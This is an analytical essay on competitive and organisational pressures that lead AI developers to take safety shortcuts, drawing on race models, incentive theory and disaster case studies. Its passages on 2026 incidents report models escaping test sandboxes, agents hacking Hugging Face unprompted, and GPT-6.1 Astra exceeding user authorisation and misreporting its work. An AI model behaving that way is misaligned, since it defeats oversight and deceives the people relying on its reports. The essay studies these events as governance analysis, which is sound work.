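OpenAI argued that the episode justified its practice of starting with limited, monitored use. After pausing access, it trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

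This is a good example of a company finding a problem early and accepting a delay to fix it, even though staff temporarily lost a tool they valued. But the approach depends on monitoring, and OpenAI had deliberately left these new safeguards off for the hacking evaluation.

The timing of earlier incidents is also relevant to what OpenAI could have expected in July. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so the incident occurred no later than about May 11. This means an OpenAI model had already escaped a sandbox before the internal team saw other models reach the internet on May 26.

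### A cost avoided or a real surprise?

OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and its test environment "highly isolated". It had tested that environment beforehand, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws. Hundreds of agents working together on an attack nobody had ordered was also new. If no reasonable developer would have expected this, OpenAI was unlucky rather than careless, and its light monitoring of the evaluation was an honest misjudgement.

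Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the breach "a foreseeable governance failure". Branch argues that OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, set the goal and conditions of the test, and leave the safeguards off. These choices show responsibility more clearly than foreseeability, since a company can choose every condition of a test and still be surprised by the result. The warnings, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed when Branch was writing in July, are much stronger evidence that the breach was foreseeable.

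After May 26, OpenAI should have known that models could leave the test environment, because some of its staff had watched it happen. The scale of the attack may well have surprised everyone, but a developer doesn't need to foresee a break-in at Hugging Face to stop a hacking test that has internet access when it shouldn't.

It is less clear that OpenAI was trying to save resources. The missing monitors are the most likely example of a safety shortcut. OpenAI used them elsewhere, so it must have left them off this test to save computing power or engineers' time, or because it thought them unnecessary. If the employees' emails were about these tests, they suggest the reason was to save time. OpenAI's explanation that it was setting priorities is consistent with this, because a company ranks its work by risk when it doesn't want to spend the resources to monitor all of it.

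The loss of earlier warnings looks like ordinary bad communication in a fast-growing company rather than a shortcut. The May observation did not reach the people who handled the July 5 incident, and that failure saved nobody anything significant. More computing power for monitors would not have fixed it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The June 27 decision to let the test continue could have been either a shortcut or a communication failure. It saved time, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff made it for that reason.

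### Harm before release

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The New York Times includes Google among these companies. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found models going beyond the limits of a test.

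These cases make the breach look less like one company's carelessness, though the Times reports that OpenAI has had more known incidents of this kind than any other company. They are weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the breach, because several developers may have trusted their test environments too much for the same reasons.

They also support Marius Hobbhahn's point that harm can come before release. A pre-launch review would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to launch it. The Next Web points out that European law has a similar gap, since the duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market. Even a review before internal deployment might not have helped, because the model was still at the research stage and escaped during a test that was part of the safety work. OpenAI now keeps frontier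 training at that stage off the live internet.

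## Why would a developer that values safety still cut it?

A developer that wants careful testing can still cut it if it expects a less careful rival to launch first. OpenAI's executives cited launch dates when two employees warned them about poor monitoring. A simple game-theory model shows when competitive pressure outweighs the risk to the developer itself.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading a new market. Each can be careful or can hurry by taking safety shortcuts. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. But if the winner hurried, its model fails badly with probability r, and then nobody gets the prize. A careful winner always keeps the prize.

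At r = 20%, hurrying against a careful rival is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64. The table shows what a developer can expect in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 20 |
| Developer hurries | 64 | 40 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is being reckless by its own standards, since each has accounted for the full 20% risk of losing the prize.

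The better choice depends on r. Against a careful rival, hurrying is better if 80(1 − r) is more than 50, which means r is below 37.5%. Against a rival that hurries, it is better if 50(1 − r) is more than 20, which means r is below 60%. So whatever the rival does, hurrying is better when r is below 37.5% and caution is better when r is above 60%.

Between those values, each developer does best to copy the other, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hurry. At r = 50%, a developer should hurry only if it thinks that likelihood is more than two-thirds. At r = 40%, the threshold falls to one in six. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the familiar argument that we must build superintelligence because otherwise "they" will. Its title is true of this game whenever r is above 37.5%.

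A developer has to act on its own estimate of r, though, and shortcuts can keep that estimate too low. Suppose r is really 65%, so that caution would always be the better choice, but only a long series of tests would show this. A developer that runs a short series finds nothing, keeps believing that r is about 20%, and hurries. A developer that understood how little a short series proves would not be reassured, but it still wouldn't know that r was 65%.

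The game also leaves out costs to anyone other than the two developers. Suppose a failed model costs other people 300. If both developers hurry at r = 20%, the expected cost to outsiders is 60, compared with a combined 80 for the developers. Raising the cost of a failure to outsiders from 300 to 3,000 would not change either developer's best choice.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts and found a similar mismatch. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. They also ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. These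 estimates are opinions about events with no track record, so the ranking is probably more useful than the percentages.

### What the published models add

The two-developer game allows only two levels of care, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team can choose any level of safety s from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability matters more than cutting precautions. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

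If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

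With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams would each choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance would rise to 80%. With half as much enmity, two teams would take no risks.

In the model, information about rivals can, surprisingly, make the race more dangerous. If two teams with μ = e = 1 know each other's capabilities, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. The average lead is one-third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies and each team in the model chooses its safety level just once. The direction of the effect is still relevant when developers propose to publish their progress.

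*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Unsafe developers move faster than safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread among 100 virtual developers that tend to imitate whoever earns more. Each developer could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move.

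Suppose developers are in a short race for a very large prize, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is unsafe, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if they avoid a setback. The group does better with everyone unsafe than with everyone safe if the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78%, because a safe developer never beats an unsafe one to the prize. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they end up unsafe. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later summary of this work, describes the unsafe choice as skipping some tests to speed up, which is very close to a safety shortcut.

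Longer races favour caution because the earnings from each round matter more than a distant prize. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe developers dominated the short race, while safe and copying developers prevailed in the long one. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough soon therefore has more reason to hurry than one that expects decades of ordinary competition.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm where the risk is below 33%, since it would slow everyone down for little benefit. This conclusion applies only to the developers. In a version of the model where setbacks spread, they affect only other participants in the race, so the 33% threshold doesn't include harm to the public. If failures also hurt the public, there is a case for regulation at a lower risk.

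*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests that companies might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, even when they expect to lose by it. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift toward speed and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing although achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Presumably each firm reasons that if it stopped, a rival would create much the same danger and get the rewards as well. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

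In all these models, safety work slows a developer down, so competition predictably reduces safety. Real safety work often does cause delays, since a company that waits another month for test results launches a month later. But unsafe products can also cause delays. OpenAI had to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and it lost weeks of training after the Hugging Face breach. If most shortcuts quickly led to setbacks like these, developers would have much less reason to take them.

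### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behaved in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game ended at random after at least five rounds and lasted about nine on average.

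The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this grew with the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The expected payoff from choosing Unsafe differed greatly between the groups. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

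Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe frequently, and about equally often at 60% and 90%. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the others had behaved. Players in that group seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper reverses the difference.

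The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because Unsafe moves had put them ahead.

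The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that shortcuts spread by imitation than to the idea that laggards take more of them. But the imitation result came from a search through the data after the main predictions had failed, so someone should repeat it. No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The players were also strangers in a short game, whereas a developer has engineers, lawyers and a reputation to consider. Even so, many players kept choosing Unsafe at 90%, when two players who both did so would probably end up with almost nothing.

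### Rewards inside the company

Competition gives a company's leaders a reason to hurry, but employees with their own deadlines and performance reviews make most of the decisions about individual tests. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks much better than others. Their example is paying teachers by test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

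Suppose an AI company pays an engineer a salary, a bonus for speed and a bonus for safety. If an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, the engineer will spend it on whichever raises the bonus more. The company could try to balance the two bonuses, but a bonus for something it measures badly depends partly on luck, and employees who dislike risk want compensation for that. In the model, this compensation grows with the variance of the measurement error, so if the typical error is ten times as large, the same bonus requires 100 times as much compensation. If the company can hardly measure safety work, it will therefore offer little or no bonus for it, and any strong bonus for speed will pull effort away from safety.

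Speed is much easier to measure than safety in AI development. Everyone knows whether a model launched on time, but a thorough test and a hasty one often both find nothing. Companies can also set precise targets for growth, as OpenAI did for daily users in 2025. So even an engineer who cares about safety may put off a test that nobody will miss to finish a feature that the whole company is waiting for.

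Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest that a developer could reduce the problem by weakening the rewards for speed, or even by paying a fixed salary. It could also give the easily measured work to some employees and the rest to others, which is an argument for a separate safety team. But a separate team doesn't solve the problem for the chief executive, who is still responsible for both the launch date and the safety decision.

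An employer can also use rules instead of rewards, for example by forbidding a launch until certain tests are complete. Such rules are most useful when good work is hard to measure. This is one reason to worry when developers loosen their written commitments, even if their staff are as conscientious as before.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from businesses such as electronics sales and franchising, so applying their theory to AI companies is an inference. The theory also doesn't capture well that many safety researchers took their jobs because they care about the work. But even dedicated researchers need computing power and colleagues' time, and the managers who allocate these have targets to meet.

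To make part of its safety effort visible, Anthropic calculated that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Managers can compare this figure with those from later weeks. But if they began to reward a higher share, teams would have a reason to describe more of their work as safety, or to run tests that use a lot of computing power and teach them little.

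### Liability and reputation

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would change the two-developer game. Suppose r is again 20%, and a hurried winner whose model fails must pay damages as well as losing the prize. Caution would then be the better choice against a careful rival if damages exceeded 87.5, and against any rival if they exceeded 200.

If outsiders lose 300 and recover all of it, both developers will be careful, but if they recover only a quarter, or 75, both will still hurry. Victims may recover little because they can't prove what caused the harm, because a case takes years, or because the developer can't pay for a very large disaster. So far no court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for harm from GPT-4o, so developers have to guess how much they would eventually have to pay.

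Reputation can work faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

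In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers the recruiting effect real and usually good, but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. He also argues that Anthropic speeds up the race for superintelligence by taking part in it, and that its best practices are still inadequate. On revenue, he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

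Staff can also pressure a company by leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August 2026 pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But concern for reputation mainly protects visible precautions that earn a company credit, such as announcing a pause. Few people outside the company will ever hear that it ran a test with half the usual number of attempts.

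### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI gave up or delayed several things in 2026 that a company determined to hurry would have gone ahead with. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October and add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28 it said it had shelved the release because the model fell short in internal tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra improved on its predecessor by giving up less easily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it was also more deceptive. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and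 alignment. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which didn't name the evaluations.

This is good evidence that a developer can act on a bad test result before customers are harmed. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

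However, OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Its customers already had a new model, and a company loses less by skipping an update than by holding back its only competitive product. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A harder test of a developer's commitment to safety would be a model that customers love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

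GPT-6 Astra was partly such a case. In August OpenAI slowed its release because the model's hacking abilities might be critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had done this before over cyber risk. OpenAI added safety testing and released the model by September 3, less than four weeks after that report, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay was short, but OpenAI had given no earlier launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how much time it lost.

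Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that this had a "real competitive cost", which they did not quantify, and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the game's terms, OpenAI chose caution without knowing the rival's move, which suggests that it either thought the risk was high or cared about more than the prize.

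#### Before harm or after it?

OpenAI made each of these decisions before the model concerned had done any reported harm to customers. GPT-6 Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, and the September halt followed an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring. So OpenAI does not always wait for an accident with a model before slowing down.

But all of them came after July, when other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach had shown the company how much harm a failure could do, which probably raised its estimate of r, and had drawn scrutiny from reporters, officials and OpenAI's own staff. Another OpenAI model had gained access to an Australian health system database. The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra might have led to the same decision without these incidents, but OpenAI had overruled its expert testers in April 2025 and let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert in June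 2026.

Developers do not always cut safety. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused access to its long-running model after a small harm, the unauthorised post on GitHub, rather than wait for a larger one.

On this evidence, OpenAI can show restraint when it has a clear warning, and it became more willing to do so after a serious accident. That is better than waiting for each new model to cause an accident. But this restraint is less useful against shortcuts, because a developer that has skipped a test may never get the warning. The public record is also skewed, since companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose proposed pauses that were rejected.

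Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public. Freedman said that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

### Proposals for shared limits

If every developer had to be careful, each would get 50 in the game instead of 40. Companies tired of the race therefore have a selfish reason to want common rules. Altman and Brockman made this argument on November 30, 2026, when they proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind less cautious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia*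 (2026).

A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Under the proposal, developers would not cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

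OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but noted that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide up text differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities without any limit would usually make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. The model has no binding agreements, though, and companies can hardly agree on a limit if none of them will say how close they are to it.

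Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. He mainly objected that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the capability score combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
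|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but weaker against OpenAI's actual proposal, which would combine it with other evaluations.

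The bigger problem is that a company can break its promise. At r = 20%, a developer gains 14 by hurrying while its rival keeps to the agreement, so a promise alone isn't enough. If others had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would need to be above 28. When r is between 37.5% and 60%, a credible promise could be enough, because each developer wants to be careful as long as the other is. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September might therefore help if they all believe the risk is high. President Trump called it "morally binding", but breaking a moral commitment carries a small penalty for a company that thinks the risk is low.

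A limit on capability also wouldn't stop a company from taking shortcuts with models below the limit, such as testing a model for three days instead of three weeks. Some of Kaplan's alternatives come closer to addressing the problem, including directly testing whether models can evade monitoring, placing outside auditors at the companies, and making developers wait before they use a new model internally to build its successor. A waiting period would reduce the reward for rushing the tests, and the auditors could tell each company whether its rivals were really being careful.

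## What keeps a shortcut hidden inside and outside the company?

Buyers of AI models can compare price, speed and skill, but they can't see how carefully a developer tested for rare dangers. They learn little more by using the model. A customer who holds ten conversations a day for three months has about a 91% chance of never encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Most customers of a careless developer therefore have the same good experience as customers of a careful one.

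### Safety work as a credence good

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, uses clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer may never learn, such as a car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying, because the expert may have charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

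Safety is only partly a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they are less likely to notice rare failures, or harm that builds up slowly or falls on other people. If a model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, the developer's paying customers may never hear of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

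When buyers can't tell how carefully a model was tested, a developer can earn more by skipping safety work. Suppose a carefully tested model costs 100 to make and a hastily tested one costs 90. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay 120 for the first and 95 for the second, so the careful developer would earn 20 and the hasty one 5. Buyers who can't tell pay one price for both, based on the share of developers they think are careful. If they think half are, the price is 107.50, and the careful developer earns 7.50 while the hasty one earns 17.50. Whatever the share, the hasty developer earns 10 more, which is the cost of the skipped safety work. As more developers hurry, the price falls, and once fewer than one in five are careful, a careful developer sells at a loss.

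Economists call this a market for lemons, after an American word for bad used cars. The real market is less bleak, because some developers care about safety for its own sake and a good reputation attracts some customers and staff. But customers and job applicants judge a company on the same incomplete information.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment that simulates such a market. Some of the lemons are as accurate as the good systems in outside tests and are worse only in another respect. In one version, buyers can learn about quality only by using the systems over several rounds. This is a fair model of ordinary reliability, but several rounds of use would teach buyers almost nothing about a rare danger.

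### The developer as its own examiner

A frontier developer chooses most of its tests, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and writes the report. Someone who reads that a model stayed below a threshold is therefore trusting the company on all four steps.

Separate checkers are useful because they make different mistakes. If four independent parties each had a 30% chance of noticing a particular weakness, there would be a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one would notice it. If a single team does all four checks using the same assumptions, the chance may stay close to 30%.

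Companies do have a practical reason to test their own models. As Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, people learn to evaluate frontier systems largely by building them. The expertise therefore collects inside the companies, and outsiders fall further behind each year. An outside body that took over all four jobs now would probably do some of them worse.

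Third-party evaluators provide a partial check, but they mostly depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026. Chan thought this dependence led to short test windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back might ask for less, choose milder words or agree to have some findings removed. Evaluators do still criticise developers, as when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its alignment tests were. But when an evaluator omits a criticism, nobody else finds out, so readers can't tell from the published criticisms how much is missing.

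Developers also decide how much outside investigators can see. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot in which outside researchers worked inside the company.

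Anthropic has since offered METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Any company with rivals would want to protect its designs, but a new architecture could also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

### How a broken rule becomes normal

Employees can see much more than evaluators, but they can stop noticing that anything is wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they keep doing it until they regard it as normal practice.

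Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and for years engineers had recorded that the rings were eroding in flight. NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

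According to Barkett and colleagues, the burden of proof at NASA had reversed by the time of Challenger's last launch. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but after repeated delays, anyone who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. The safe return of all 24 earlier shuttle missions was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, and none of those missions had launched in such cold.

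In Vaughan's explanation, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. The rival explanation is that managers are "amoral calculators" who knowingly break a rule because they expect to gain more than they lose. The two developers racing for a prize in the previous section were calculators of this kind. A calculator's shortcut is easier to uncover, because the manager knows about it and may have written it down, whereas people who regard a practice as normal have no reason to record it as a lapse or report it.

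Gradual change can also hide a shortcut from someone who has all the documents. If outsiders compare each release with the one before, a developer that cuts its testing by 10% every time shows only a small drop at each release. After ten releases, it does about 35% of the original testing.

#### Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. A software system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing had put larger engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. MCAS compensated for the way the engines changed the plane's handling. It started as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more authority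 and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, was responsible for certifying the plane, but Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the agency had come to trust Boeing's work when it should have checked it.

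Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI, where developers write, run and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. If anything, AI developers face less outside control than Boeing did. Boeing still needed a certificate from the FAA, whereas a frontier developer largely decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold that it also set.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

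Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from these accidents and earlier research: production pressure, reassurance from past success, information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and weakened independent oversight. They believe these mechanisms also operate in frontier developers.

The evidence is strongest for production pressure. When OpenAI's executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing launch dates, they put the burden of proof on the people who wanted a delay, as managers did at NASA.

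The way past success reassures developers is harder to document because it happens in people's heads. If a model passes its tests and then runs without incident, its developer may conclude that the model and the tests were good enough, and use similar tests on a more capable successor. Similar complacency may help explain why OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026.

Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began when a relief valve stuck open, to show how information gets lost. Over the years, operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without systematically reporting them. People inside the plant knew facts that mattered for safety, but those facts didn't reach the people with the authority and knowledge to act. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, and it results from ordinary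 division of labour rather than concealment. Something very similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when word of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders handling the July 5 incident.

The argument that oversight has eroded fits AI less well. Barkett and colleagues consider this erosion perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms, but they also call AI governance "embryonic", so there has been little oversight to erode. Most of the bodies that might oversee AI have yet to gain the kind of independence that the FAA lost. The closest example of real erosion is Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations had access.

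*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a similar process at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, in which ethical review keeps its formal place but loses influence as competition increases. Reviewers may only be able to advise, or so many departments may share responsibility that no one is clearly accountable. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. But the study relies on governance documents, public statements and reports, which rarely show how internal disagreements were settled, so it is more useful as a description of what to look for than as proof that this process took place.

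### What studies of disasters can't show

Barkett and colleagues chose the three accidents they studied because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Studying only disasters cannot show whether the four mechanisms make them more likely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organisations have all four mechanisms and nine of those have a disaster, as does one of the other 100. Someone who studied only the ten disasters would find the mechanisms in nine of them and might well blame the mechanisms, even though the disaster rate is 1% in both groups. To learn whether drift is dangerous, researchers would also have to study organisations that drifted and came to no harm, and those seldom open their records.

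Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is fairly good evidence that competent people stop noticing when they depart from their own rules. If this drift is that common and disasters are rare, drift alone predicts little about when a disaster will happen, but a shortcut can stay hidden without ever causing one.

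AI companies are also more aware of the danger than NASA and Boeing were at a comparable stage, because they employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems might fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The evidence differs too, since engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring but often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation.

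The departures of safety researchers and the changes to safety policies are equally consistent with drift and with learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by timing. A company that is learning would revise its policies when it gets new safety information, while one that is drifting would revise them when its competitors move.

The record on that test is mixed so far. Anthropic justified dropping its commitment to pause partly by pointing to what competitors might do. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its rules on alerts after its models broke into Hugging Face. This shows that OpenAI learned from the incident, but most organisations become stricter after a serious accident. A company that became stricter after a near miss would be a better sign.

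### The price of speaking up

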